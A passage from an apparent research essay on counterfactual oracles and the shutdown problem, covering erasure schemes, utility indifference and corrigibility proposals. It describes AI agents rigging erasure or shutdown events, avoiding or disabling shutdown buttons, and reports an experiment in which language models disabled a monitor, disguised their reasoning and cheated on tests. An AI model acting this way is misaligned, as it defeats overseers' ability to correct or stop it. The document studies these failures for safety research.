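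These shifts look small because raising the forecast by 1 raises the profit by only 0.6, and only when somebody recovers the answer. The effect of a persuasive message hidden in the forecast isn't limited to that rate. With the faulty switch, one leak in 1,000 was enough for a hidden message to gain the oracle far more than it lost in accuracy. The oracle's incentive is the same whether a switch or a person leaks the answer.

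Someone could recover a withheld answer without stealing it. A routine backup might copy the file to a server that the staff can search, or a client who lost money because they didn't have the forecast might persuade a court to order its release. People will also try harder to recover a forecast if the oracle has usually been right.

Once the recorder has delivered the reward, reading the answer can no longer affect that episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke still specify that people never see it, which is safer because the oracle might turn out to optimize for later episodes too. The recorder could encrypt the answer with a key that nobody else holds, then destroy both after scoring. If a fault destroyed the key before scoring, Alice would lose one scored episode.

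### Asking again

Armstrong's rule in 2017 was that Alice must not ask the question again until the recorder has finished. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain why, using two oracles with outputs o₁ and o₂ and erasure events E₁ and E₂. If E₁ happens and Alice puts the same question to the second oracle, the first may have anticipated this. Its best answer is

o₁ = E(F | E₁),

the expected value of F when nobody reads the first answer. Alice wanted

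E(F | E₁, E₂),

the expected value when nobody reads either answer. The two can differ because, after E₁, she will probably read what the second oracle says.

For the company, suppose Alice is willing to ask once more and then give up. The second oracle is the last in line. The recorder scores it only if both answers go unread, so it forecasts 6. After an erasure of the first answer, there is a 99% chance that people read this 6 and the company earns 7.8, and a 1% chance that they read nothing and it earns 6. The first oracle therefore forecasts

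0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.782.

If Alice is willing to ask twice more, there is another oracle in front of these two, and it has to predict what happens when people read 7.782. In general, if the next oracle in line would say x, the one before it says

0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01x = 4.158 + 0.604x.

(The last term on the left is 0.01x because x is the next oracle's own estimate of the profit if its answer goes unread too.)

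| Further times Alice is willing to ask | First oracle's forecast | Profit once people read it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 7.78 | 8.87 |
| 2 | 8.86 | 9.51 |
| 3 | 9.51 | 9.91 |
| 10 | 10.47 | 10.48 |
| No limit | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The forecasts approach 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that erasure was meant to exclude. Every forecast in the sequence is honest, as are those from the oracles of two rival firms.

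Alice doesn't have to ask again for this to happen. With a 1% chance of erasure, she would need a third answer only once in 10,000 questions. But the oracle chooses every forecast as if nobody will read it, so it always takes into account what she would do in that case. If she would ask twice more, she reads 8.86 instead of 6 even in the 99% of episodes where the answer isn't erased.

A private resolution not to ask again therefore helps only if the oracle predicts that she will keep it. The forecast would be about 6.19 if she asked again after 10% of all erasures (including erasures of repeated questions), 7.28 if she did so after 50%, and 9.51 after 90%. An oracle that learns from past erased episodes will infer from the recorded profits how often she asks again, whatever she promises.

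Rubi and Johannes think operators would probably ask again, because they want all their questions answered, and might rephrase the question or break it up. Suppose the machine withholds the profit forecast, so Alice asks for next year's revenue and gets 50, then asks for costs and gets 44. She has never repeated her question, but she now has a profit forecast of 6. Rubi and Johannes describe this as a general problem, because an oracle's answers to different questions are logically connected, so the ones people read can reveal a withheld answer. A lock that compared the wording of questions would not catch this.

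A lock that blocked all questions until the recorder had finished would work on Alice's own machine, but it would leave her without the oracle for long periods if she asked about the distant future. The pause proposed in Armstrong's contest as a defence against hostile messages, N days without oracles after the erasure of an N-day forecast, would have the same effect and drawback. If Alice asked one question a day about something a year away, she could use the oracle for about 100 days on average and then not for a year, which is about 22% of the time. If her questions were about the next day, she could use it about 99% of the time.

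### Whether one repeat does any harm

A single repeat can be harmless. For example, suppose a student will pass an exam unless an oracle tells her that she will fail. An ordinary oracle could tell her so and be right. If she instead has two counterfactual oracles, and consults the second only if the first one's answer is erased, both predict a pass. The second predicts what happens if she hears nothing, which is that she passes. The first predicts what happens if its own answer is erased. She then hears either the second's prediction or nothing, and passes in both cases, so the first also predicts a pass.

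The argument is sound for any finite line of oracles, because the last oracle's forecast starts from a world in which nobody has read anything. For the company, one repeat even brings the forecast closer to what happens after people read it. The forecast is 1.8 too low without a repeat and about 1.1 too low with one.

Alice no longer has a clear idea of what the number means. An investor can correct a forecast of 6 for the market's reaction, but to interpret a forecast of 7.78, the investor also needs to know how often the oracle expected Alice to ask again, which even Alice may not know. It is also not obvious why someone who asks again after one erasure would stop after two.

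A longer line of repeat questions can do more damage when several different forecasts would each prove correct if announced. In the bank example from Oesterheld and colleagues, this is true of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run. If the chance would be 65% with no forecast and Alice is willing to ask once more, the oracle announces 66%. If she is willing to ask ten more times, it announces about 83%, and the figure keeps rising towards 90% as the line gets longer. If the chance with no forecast is 30%, the figure moves towards 10% instead. As long as the line has an end, the chance with no forecast determines which way the figure moves, and no oracle chooses between the two outcomes.

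If Alice would keep asking forever, there is no last oracle and no starting point. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are then all consistent with every oracle in the line being honest, so the choice between them has to depend on something other than accuracy. Heitzig warns that any rule a system uses to choose among self-consistent reports can be used to steer events towards a goal.

Identical oracles may not need to work through the line at all. Suppose the oracle uses evidential decision theory, so that it treats its answer as evidence of what an identical oracle will say when Alice asks again. Whatever it writes, she will eventually read the same thing from a copy. With a forecast of o, the company then earns 4.2 + 0.6o on average, and the forecast misses by

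4.2 − 0.4o,

which is zero at 10.5. The oracle goes straight there.

In the bank example, each of these linked oracles can count on people reading its answer from a copy. It would therefore face the same choice as an ordinary oracle, which gets its best score by declaring a bank run certain. Erasure then achieves nothing, even though the machine keeps every withheld answer secret. *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* argues that oracles which reason this way could also cooperate through their answers to bring about an AI that rewards them all.

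### Assuming that every later answer goes unread

A commenter under *Oracle paper* suggested a way to let Alice ask as often as she liked. The oracle would predict as if people will ignore all its future answers, not just the current one. In the company example, its answer would then be 6 every time, because its forecast would no longer include the line of readers.

Armstrong replied that the oracle would then be describing a world in which Alice asks n times and every answer disappears. That world has probability εⁿ, where ε is the chance of one erasure. Alice would probably act very frustrated there, and her behaviour would determine all the oracle's answers.

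Suppose Alice thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that her switch has jammed in the erasing position. She should raise that to about 9% after one erasure, 91% after two in a row, and 99.9% after three. By then she has good reason to call a technician, who may open the machine and find the stored answers. The oracle's forecast would describe a company whose investors had experienced these events, rather than the undisturbed world Alice meant to ask about.

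The scored world would also be rare enough for Christiano's warning about conditioning on extremely unlikely events to apply. If ε is 1%, three erasures in a row happen one time in a million.

Armstrong thought reducing ε was better than allowing repeats. With a 1% chance of erasure and one repeat, Alice ends up without an answer once in 10,000 questions. She can get the same result by setting ε to one in 10,000 and never repeating a question, and the forecast is then an uncontaminated 6. But to collect 100 scored episodes for training, she would need about a million questions instead of 10,000. This may be acceptable for an oracle that already forecasts well, but one that still has to learn from its erased episodes would learn very slowly.

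### Oracles that belong to other people

Alice can lock her own machine but not her competitors'. Two firms' oracles with separate draws can push each other's forecasts up to about 10.4 even if neither oracle reasons about the other. If Alice trains her oracle on erased episodes in which recorded profits were 7.8 because investors were reading a rival's forecast of 6, it will learn to forecast 7.8. The rival's oracle will then learn from episodes in which people read that forecast.

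Under Armstrong's contest rules, other oracles generally can't be used on the same problem, and anyone who wants to run several must explain why this would work. Competing firms aren't bound by such a rule. Rubi and Johannes point out that removing one oracle from a collection hardly changes the collection's influence, so an oracle that assumes only its own answer is hidden behaves much like an ordinary one.

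A shared draw solves the problem if every firm uses it, because E₁ and E₂ are then the same event. But suppose there are three firms, and investors react to the average of the forecasts they can see. If two firms share a draw and the third has its own, all three forecasts go back to about 10.4. The third firm does this much damage only if investors give its forecasts as much weight as the others'.

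The firms would also have to coordinate their timing. Suppose one asks about semiconductor prices on Monday and the other on Wednesday. If both use Monday's random number, the result may reach the second oracle before it answers. If the second firm uses a new number on Wednesday, the draws are separate again. The firms could avoid both problems by locking both answers before a single broadcast from a public beacon and agreeing that neither would ask again until both recorders had finished.

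After an erasure, though, the whole industry would have no forecasts, possibly for months, and the first firm to break the agreement would have the only forecast. Everybody would also know about the erasure as soon as the beacon published its number. Prices might move on that news alone, but the movement would not depend on what any oracle had written.

### Outcomes that people have to enter

When no public record supplies the value of F, a person may have to enter it. That person is in the world where the answer was erased, and may well know that a forecast will be compared with the value they enter. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* requires the answer to be sealed, which prevents it from directly influencing that value, but the person can still guess what the answer contains.

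Suppose the right value is 6, but the oracle's published forecasts have been running high and Alice expects the withheld answer was 8. She respects the oracle, so she compromises and enters 7. Training moves the oracle towards 7, which is what she expects next time, so she enters 6.5. The error halves at each step and eventually disappears. But if she has no firm opinion of her own, she enters 8, and the error persists. She is more likely to lack a firm opinion on a question such as how important coffee is to the economy than on a profit she can look up.

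Alice therefore has to avoid looking at the withheld answer and also judge the outcome as she would have if no oracle existed, even though she knows that her entry will determine the oracle's reward. She could pass the job to a survey firm that routinely rates such claims and doesn't know about the oracle. But if she ordered ratings only after erasures, the firm could learn to recognise those cases, so she would have to order a rating for every question. With a 1% chance of erasure, she would pay for 100 ratings, on average, for each one she used.

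Some questions require much more work from the people involved. In one entry in Armstrong's contest, the oracle predicted what a committee would recommend doing next, and its users would then carry out the recommendation. After an erasure, a real committee has to meet and decide. If it recommends trying an action, somebody has to take that action, and the committee has to describe or score the consequences. If the members spent the meeting wondering what the oracle had predicted, the oracle would learn to predict the decisions of a committee that was trying to guess its predictions.

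In Evan Hubinger's proposal, a person answers the main question with the oracle's help on sub-questions, so people consult an oracle during the erased episode by design. Another participant asked whether the oracle might shape its answers to the sub-questions to make the main answer easier to predict. The reply was that each answer is scored only on its own question, and that an oracle that cared about its other scores would be a problem anyway. This is right about the oracle's motive if the oracle reasons causally and cares only about the current question. But the person's final answer still depends on what the oracle says, and if a sub-question only rewords the main question, Alice is again asking the oracle the main question.

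### Hiding the erasure

If Alice didn't know that the machine had withheld anything, she would not ask again, open the file or guess at its contents. The machine could arrange this by showing her a substitute forecast whenever it erased the real one. Rubi and Johannes suggest something similar for an imagined world without the oracle. A simpler oracle with a fixed set of probabilities takes its place, so that people there feel no pressure to look for another.

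The oracle would then predict how people react to the substitute. If the machine always displayed 5, the company would earn 4.2 + 3 = 7.2, and the oracle would forecast 7.2. This forecast doesn't depend on the real answer, and it is easy to interpret as long as Alice's designers record the substitute. Rubi and Johannes warn that the oracle must have no control over the choice of substitute.

A convincing substitute is harder to find than a harmless one. If the machine always displayed 5 as the substitute for a company that usually makes 10, Alice would soon guess that the real answer had been withheld. The most convincing substitute would be a forecast from last year's version of the oracle, but then each version would be trained on people's reactions to the one before, and the forecasts would again climb towards 10.5.

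The designers would also be deceiving the people they meant to protect. In one episode out of 100, Alice would make a decision based on a forecast that the machine had made worse by design. She might accept this in advance for a stock purchase, as long as nobody told her which forecasts were substitutes until the recorder had finished. A doctor choosing a treatment might not accept it. If a question calls for a medical trial after an erasure, at least the people running the trial would have to know that the answer had been withheld.

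## The same requirement when the event is a shutdown

Just as an oracle may gain by changing its chance of erasure, an agent with almost any goal may gain by changing its chance of shutdown, because it usually achieves less after people switch it off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed a way to remove this incentive, seven years before he described the counterfactual oracle.

He imagines an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, and a guard with a finger on a detonator who will destroy it at the first sign that it is turning against people. A sufficiently intelligent AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. If it valued its destruction exactly as much as success, it would have no reason to do so, because a plan without that step is simpler and less likely to fail. The guard could then still stop it.

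Nobody could set these two values equal by hand. That would require knowing how much the AI values a successful defection, and anyone who knew that could set the value to zero. Armstrong's method instead takes the figure from the AI's own expectations.

### Compensating an agent for what it loses

Let X be a random event that comes out as 1 or 0, where 1 leads to the explosion. The method sorts all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to X. Within a group E, it separates the worlds where X comes out as 1, called E₁, from those where it comes out as 0, called E₀. (Here E stands for a group of worlds, not for erasure.) If u is the AI's original utility function, and U(E₁) and U(E₀) are its average values in the two sets of worlds, the corrected utility of each world in E₁ is

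v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Every other world keeps its original utility.

Suppose the AI expects an average utility of 2 if X is 1 and 10 if X is 0. The correction adds 8 to every world in E₁, so both averages become 10. If p is the chance that X is 1, the AI's expected utility is 10p + 10(1 − p), which is 10 for every p. The AI therefore makes the same decisions before X whatever p is, and it won't use any resources to change p. Within E₁ it still prefers better worlds to worse ones, because the correction adds the same 8 to each.

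The bonus in the oracle's score had the same purpose, but Alice had to work out its size in advance, whereas here the AI's own beliefs determine it. The AI also has no report to exaggerate, because the calculation is part of what it maximises. However, the method works only if somebody can read and rewrite the AI's utility function, and a trained neural network may not contain one in a form people can edit. Armstrong adds that people probably couldn't sort the possible worlds into groups themselves, and that leaving this to the AI could be dangerous.

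He would rather use a quantum measurement for X than a coin toss, because the probability of a quantum result stays constant, whereas a clever AI might work out how a coin will land. U(E₀) is the total utility of the worlds in E₀, weighted by probability, divided by their total probability. If it becomes certain that X will be 1, both totals are zero. The AI would then have to divide zero by zero to correct its utilities, which might cause errors in its software.

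A constant probability also helps an AI that can't yet tell some histories apart. Armstrong proves that the AI can apply one correction to several groups at once and refine it later. The proof assumes that X is independent of everything that happened before it, and this assumption includes the fixed-chance condition.

Even a perfect measurement doesn't protect the wire that runs from the measuring device to the explosives. Armstrong assumes that a result of 1 will set them off with very high probability. Before the measurement, the AI won't spend resources to cut the wire, because its expected utility equals U(E₀), the average in worlds where the explosives never get a signal. For the same reason, it won't spend resources to protect the wire, and it would take the copper if it had another use for it. Once X has come out as 1, the correction is a fixed number and surviving is still better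 for the AI than exploding, so it would cut the wire if it had even a moment before the explosion.

### Putting the random event in the wire

A later version of the method, "false thermodynamic miracles", uses the wire itself as the source of randomness. A signal travels down a wire through a noisy gas and almost always arrives intact. Very rarely, the gas molecules happen to erase it and leave a random signal in its place, which is the "miracle". The AI gets a constant utility C in every world without a miracle, as the oracle does in read episodes, so only the worlds with a miracle affect what it does.

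Suppose the wire leads to a second AI, which starts only if it receives a particular 100-bit code and otherwise deletes itself. People send the code, so the second AI will almost certainly start. But the first AI acts as if the second won't start, because after a miracle the wire delivers 100 random bits, which match the code with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

When the code arrives, the first AI has to change its plans, because the only worlds that still matter to it are those where the noise replaced the code with an identical code, and the second AI is running in those worlds too. The first AI knew it would probably have to change its plans, but it didn't prepare for this because in nearly all the worlds where it happens, nothing the first AI does affects its utility.

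The design assumes that the AI can neither cause a miracle nor make one more likely. If it could do either by heating the gas, it would have a reason to heat it whenever it expected more than C in a world with a miracle. Ruling this out may require a careful definition of a miracle. The designers also have to consider how people would react to a real miracle, because the AI plans for worlds where one happens. Similarly, the oracle has to predict how Alice will react to a blank screen.

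### The robot with the wristbands

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a more general kind of reward, the compound reward, which has the form

R = I₀R₀ + I₁R₁ + I₂R₂ + …

Each I is 1 if its event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and each R is the reward that applies when that event happens. All the events must be unriggable. The oracle's reward is I_E · S(f, o), where E is again erasure. This is a compound reward whose second term, for episodes in which the output is read, is zero.

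An agent that can influence which event happens will steer towards the one that earns it the most reward, as the concert robot did when it gave everyone a wristband. Half the guests are old enough to drink, and the robot loses a point for asking for ID. It averages 0.99 points per guest by giving everyone a wristband, compared with about 0.5 if it gave them only to guests who looked old enough.

Now suppose that the only guests who count are the 1% whom a human checks at random. The table compares the robot's options, using the probabilities in the example (a guest's appearance is right two times out of three).

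| Guest | Robot's choice at the door | Average reward when every guest counts | Average reward for a guest whom a human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks old enough | Gives a wristband | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Looks old enough | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Looks too young | Gives a wristband | 0.99 | −0.33 |
| Looks too young | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

When only checked guests count, the robot does best by giving wristbands to those who look old enough and refusing the rest. If it gives out an undeserved wristband, the human takes the wristband away, and the robot loses a point instead of gaining a drink sale. Like the oracle's erasure, the check makes the whole reward depend on a small random sample of cases in which manipulation doesn't increase the reward.

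Armstrong and O'Rourke call this effective disbelief, because the robot acts as if it disbelieved in unchecked guests. Write Z for the event that no human checks, and c for the constant reward the robot then gets. Its expected reward is

c · P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) · E[R | not Z].

As long as the robot can't change P(Z), only the last factor affects its choices. If it could draw the human's attention to particular guests, it would pick those who looked old enough, since each of them is worth a third of a point when checked. The method also doesn't make the robot a better judge of age, so about a third of the guests it gives wristbands to are still too young.

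### Two ways to replace an event that the agent can rig

Effective disbelief requires an unriggable event. When the event is riggable, Armstrong and O'Rourke replace it with one the agent can't change. Their policy counterfactual asks whether the event would have happened if the agent had always followed some default policy. For the robot, the default is to ask every guest for ID. Under that policy, a guest would have a wristband exactly when the guest is old enough, so the robot's reward at the bar depends on age and not on the wristbands it gave out. Asking everyone for ID would earn a very poor reward, but the robot never has to do it, because the default policy is only used to define the event.

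With the causal counterfactual, the real event still determines the reward. The method uses two stand-ins that the robot can't rig. "A human checked the guest and found valid ID" replaces "the guest has a wristband", and "a human checked the guest and found no valid ID" replaces "the guest has no wristband". The robot earns a point for a drink if the first stand-in is true and loses a point if the second is.

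The robot gains nothing from extra wristbands at the door, because they don't change how many guests a human will check or how many of those have valid ID. At the bar, a wristband rules out the possibility that a human checked this guest and found no ID, so the robot can only gain by serving the drink. For a guest who looked old enough and got a wristband without any correction, the probability that a human checked and found valid ID is 2/299, or about 0.7%. That small chance is enough to make the robot serve the drink, because nothing else affects its reward at the bar.

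A stand-in can never be more probable than the lowest probability the agent could give the real event. At least one of the two must also remain possible whatever happens. The random checks make this achievable for the robot: because a human might correct any wristband, the robot can't guarantee that a guest will or won't have one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also adapt the 2010 compensation to an agent that changes from one reward to another. At the change, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to what it could still have earned under the old reward, minus what it expects to earn under the new one. If the robot receives this correction when it moves from the door to the bar, the subtraction cancels everything it would have gained from extra wristbands, so its choices at the door depend only on the door reward. But the agent would expect neither gain nor loss from deleting the correction,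 so it has no incentive to keep it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected new reward to make the correction more stable.

### Why a shutdown can't be pure noise

Alice can make erasure as random as she likes, because it doesn't matter which answers the machine withholds. A shutdown button that stopped an AI on a random 1% of days, whatever the AI did, would be useless, because it would stop a harmless AI as often as a dangerous one. People need to press the button when they see something alarming, and what they see depends on the AI. Suppose they press it 90% of the time when the AI's plan is dangerous and 1% of the time when it is harmless. The AI then determines the chance of shutdown by choosing a plan, so a good shutdown button is riggable by design.

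The policy counterfactual stops the AI from influencing whether it must shut down, but it also stops people from shutting the AI down in response to what it does. Suppose the AI has to shut down only if people would have pressed the shutdown button had it stood idle all day. If it does something alarming and they press the button, it can carry on, because they wouldn't have pressed it had the AI been idle. Armstrong and O'Rourke accept that this method is no use when humans need actual control.

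The causal counterfactual looks more promising. For example, noise might overwrite the signal from the button on one day in 10,000, half the time with "stop" and half the time with "continue". The AI's reward counts only on those days. Because the AI can't tell a "stop" that people sent from one that the noise produced, it obeys both. It also gains nothing by persuading or threatening the people at the button, because the noise replaces their signal on every day that counts.

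This scheme could fail if the AI can smash the receiver and make sure that no "stop" ever arrives. The lowest probability to which it can bring a "stop" is then zero, so the limit on the stand-ins requires the stand-in for "stop" to have a probability of zero too. After a real "stop", neither stand-in would be possible, and the AI would have no reward left to guide it. The method can cope with an AI that influences the people sending the signal, as long as the AI can't disable the receiver.

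### What happens when people press a button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues applied compensation directly to a button press. Their agent takes an action a₁, observes whether people have pressed the button, and then takes a second action. It has a normal utility function, U_N, for when they haven't pressed it, and a shutdown function, U_S, for when they have. The agent should shut down after a press, do nothing to prevent or cause one, and build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too. Otherwise, it should maximise U_N.

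Giving shutdown a fixed value doesn't meet this requirement. If the value is too low, the agent will give up some utility to keep the shutdown button from being pressed. If it is too high, the agent will give up some utility to get the button pressed, and an agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful so that people press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends building AIs that want to be off and treats this danger as less serious. It argues that an AI with access to its own off-button would just push it.

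Soares and colleagues therefore add a correction to U_S that depends on the first action:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

With this correction, the expected utility of a₁ is E[U_N | no press; a₁], whatever the chance of a press. The agent shuts down if people press the button, and it won't give up any utility to change the chance that they do. Until someone presses it, the agent acts like a U_N-maximiser that is sure nobody will, which is effective disbelief again. But researchers found two serious faults in this correction.

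One problem is that the agent won't make any effort to keep its shutdown working. In the paper's example, the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. The table gives invented utilities for software that stops the machines when a button is pressed and for software that ignores the button.

| Software | U_N if nobody presses | U_S if people press | Correction | Total if people press |
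|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the press | 100.01 | −1,000 | 1,100.01 | 100.01 |

The agent prefers the software that ignores the press, because the correction offsets the whole loss of 1,000 and adds the extra 0.01. Soares and colleagues think this fault is hard to fix, since this offset is central to how the method balances the two cases. The oracle has no comparable choice as long as engineers build its switch and the oracle cannot alter it.

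The other fault is that the agent can use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the only worlds without a press are those where the coin landed heads, so its expected utility rises to 10. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to destructive behaviour after every disappointment, so that people would press the button. It would also have a reason to stop them from pressing it after good news.

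The oracle with the faulty wiring did something similar when it chose an even answer so that the recorder would score it only on heads. In both cases, keeping the chance of the event fixed is not enough. If people already pressed the button at random half the time, an arm that replaced their presses by pressing the button whenever the coin landed tails would leave the chance at 1/2 but still raise the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10.

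Armstrong's 2010 formula fails differently here. It corrects each history separately, and the coin lands before the press, so it calculates a separate correction for tails. But with the arm in place, there are no worlds where the coin lands tails and nobody presses the button, so the formula again divides zero by zero. Using a quantum measurement instead of the button would prevent this, because the agent couldn't make the measurement's result depend on the coin, as it can with a button that an arm can press.

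Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article with the same title as Armstrong's paper, describes several attempted repairs. One assigns a fixed weight of 25% to worlds where the button is pressed and 75% to worlds where it isn't, regardless of the real probabilities. An agent could then buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if it loses, and act as if the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed treating the press as if an outside intervention had caused it, which breaks its connection to the lottery. According to Arbital, the agent might then assign almost no probability to the actual world, where the press is connected to other events.

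Some simple learning systems avoid the problem because they can't represent it. Q-learning, a standard form of trial-and-error learning, values a situation by the best action available next, so interruptions don't teach it that the situation is bad. Sarsa, a similar method, learns from the action it actually takes next, so it may learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. A corrective reward fixes this by updating Sarsa as if nobody had interfered. As Arbital points out, a generally intelligent system would probably understand that people could switch it off, so this fix may not carry over.

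### Going around the button

The agent in Soares and colleagues' model always finds out whether people have pressed the button. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) studies an AI that can avoid the places where the button works. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI learns a person's values from their actions. Carey's AI has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, people lose 50 points, which averages to a loss of 2.5 points over all cases. Since they can never gain more than 2 points, the project isn't worth running unless they can stop a faulty AI.

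A button that always works solves this. People can then expect 0.9 points, because they get 1 from a sound AI and lose nothing on a faulty one. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down fails because a sound AI would shut down too. Carey therefore tries a simple form of indifference, in which the reward for shutting down equals whatever the AI would have expected once it reached the button. If avoiding the button slightly reduces the AI's reward, the AI does not avoid it, and people can stop it. If avoiding the button slightly increases the reward, perhaps because the button's parts are useful for something else, the AI avoids it and people again face the loss of 50 points.

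Extending the compensation could make the AI always exactly indifferent to shutdown, but its choice would then often be undefined, because it would have no preference between the options. Carey considers letting people break the ties, but the AI would then defer to them whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, and there would be little point in giving it autonomy.

An erasure is harder to get around than a shutdown. The oracle's answer passes through one switch, and the machine can score a default forecast if the oracle misses its deadline. An agent that moves around and builds things has many more ways to avoid being shut down without touching the button.

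### Saying what counts as a shutdown

The designers also have to define the event. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown, which the AI can block or cause, as a variable with two values. This simplifies proofs, but in practice it's unclear what the variable refers to. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI in the middle of a construction job should stop all its machines at once, which might endanger people nearby. If it should instead dismantle what it has built before shutting down, parts of it must keep running for hours or days, and the designers have to decide when it counts as off.

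*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single numerical reward, added up over time, can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' requirements across a certain class of decision problems. In these problems, an agent can switch itself off or permanently replace its later rewards with a higher constant.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) defines the event by the channel through which a command arrives. Developers name certain "designated channels", and the agent should accept shutdowns and other changes to its goal that arrive through them. The agent can refuse any such command without penalty. Its reward for an action is the value it predicts the action would have if it refused, plus a small bonus if it actually accepts.

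Suppose, with invented values, that an agent heading for a target expects 10 points if it goes straight there and refuses to shut down, 9 if it makes a detour to disable the shutdown signal, and 5 if it goes straight there and obeys. Ordinarily it would refuse. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight there and obeying earns 10.1, the detour earns at most 9.1, and refusing earns 10. The agent gets this reward when it chooses an action, before carrying it out, so later events can't change it. The oracle's read episodes close early for the same reason.

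Hudson tested this on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The models learned that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed version of their goal, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time. The experiment shows that models can follow such a goal when it is explained in the prompt, which is easier than making them adopt it through training.

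Carey's problem with the button's parts remains. If dismantling the button were worth 10.2 points for its own sake, the transformed agent would dismantle it. Hudson asks developers to ensure that disrupting a channel always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off, and notes that an AI might still block a shutdown as a side effect of something else. The definition also leaves people to decide who may use the channels. In one gridworld test, the agent was meant to disable a shutdown signal that didn't come through a designated channel, so a bystander with good reason to stop the agent would have no official way to do it.

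In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies to a theorem by Elliott Thornley by replacing the shutdown button with a request. The theorem is about an agent that can leave its button alone, prevent a press or press it itself. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. He proves that such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it expects to do better without one, and will cause a press if it expects to do better after one.

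Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what the agent learns when somebody asks it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about people might then prefer to be off. Thorstad also drops the rule against causing a shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. Such a request carries information, unlike Alice's random draw, which she deliberately keeps unrelated to her question.

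Whether the reply works depends on what has gone wrong with the agent. The faulty AI in Carey's example learns from people, but because of the sign error, it expects either 2 or 54 points from carrying on, depending on what they value. Both are better than stopping, so no request gives it a reason to stop. Thorstad would say that an AI can be imperfect without being so badly wrong that it ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe. That may be true of most faulty AIs, but the guard with the detonator is there in case one does ignore the warning.

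## Designs in which the erasure happens only in the AI's model

A physical erasure needs a sound draw, a working switch and people who leave a blank screen alone. Several proposals avoid all this by moving the erasure into the AI's own model of the world. The AI predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer and reports that prediction, and Alice reads it every time. The chance of erasure then has no place in the oracle's calculation. In exchange, the model has to be right about a situation that may never have occurred. (The worked figures below are ordinary arithmetic on invented examples and on Armstrong's company.)

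### Incentives as paths in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse oracles with causal influence diagrams. Each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first can affect the second. A rectangle marks a decision, an octagon marks the utility the agent maximises, and a circle marks anything else. A dotted arrow from a node into a decision means the agent knows the value of that node when it decides.

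An agent has an intervention incentive on a variable if it could raise its best expected utility by setting that variable as well as making its own decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone is enough to tell whether such an incentive is possible. The first step is to remove every dotted arrow that carries useless information. For example, a fitness app that already sees a step count learns nothing from a distance estimate computed from it. An intervention incentive on a variable is then possible exactly when a path of the remaining arrows leads from that variable to the utility. If a path also leads from the decision to the variable, the agent may be able to act on the incentive.

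The diagram of an ordinary oracle contains the path

answer → state of the world → reward,

so the oracle can have both the incentive to influence the world and the means to do it. For the counterfactual oracle, Everitt and colleagues break this path at a different arrow in each mode. The read-mode diagram has no arrow into the reward, and the reward-mode diagram has none from the answer to the world.

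A single diagram with the coin as an extra node would fail the test. Both arrows would have to stay, because each operates after one of the coin's results, and the diagram can't show that they never operate together. The test would indicate a possible incentive to influence the world, even though the procedure doesn't create one. Using two diagrams avoids this false alarm, but if the answer could affect the coin, it would also hide a real problem, the path answer → coin → reward.

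### Two copies of the world

In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues draw the counterfactual oracle without a coin. Their diagram is a twin network, which contains two copies of the world that start from the same circumstances. People read the answer in only one copy, and the reward depends on the answer and on the other copy. The answer can affect only the copy in which people read it, and no path leads from that copy to the reward. The oracle therefore has no incentive to influence its readers, and there is no coin for it to influence.

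However, nobody can observe this reward directly. If people read the forecast, the only profit anyone can observe that year is the one the company made after they read it. Everitt and colleagues point to the coin procedure as a concrete way to train such an oracle. Without the coin, the recorder would have to calculate the profit the company would have made if nobody had read the forecast. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) gives the standard method, which is to infer the hidden circumstances from what happened, replace the action, and run the same mechanism again.

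This is easy for Armstrong's company because we know how its profit is determined. It earns 70% of its unread profit plus 60% of the forecast that people read. Suppose people read a forecast of 6 and the company earns 8.5. The forecast contributed 3.6, and the remaining 4.9 is 70% of 7, so the unread profit would have been 7. The forecast missed by 1, so it scores −1. Alice could score every answer this way and never withhold one.

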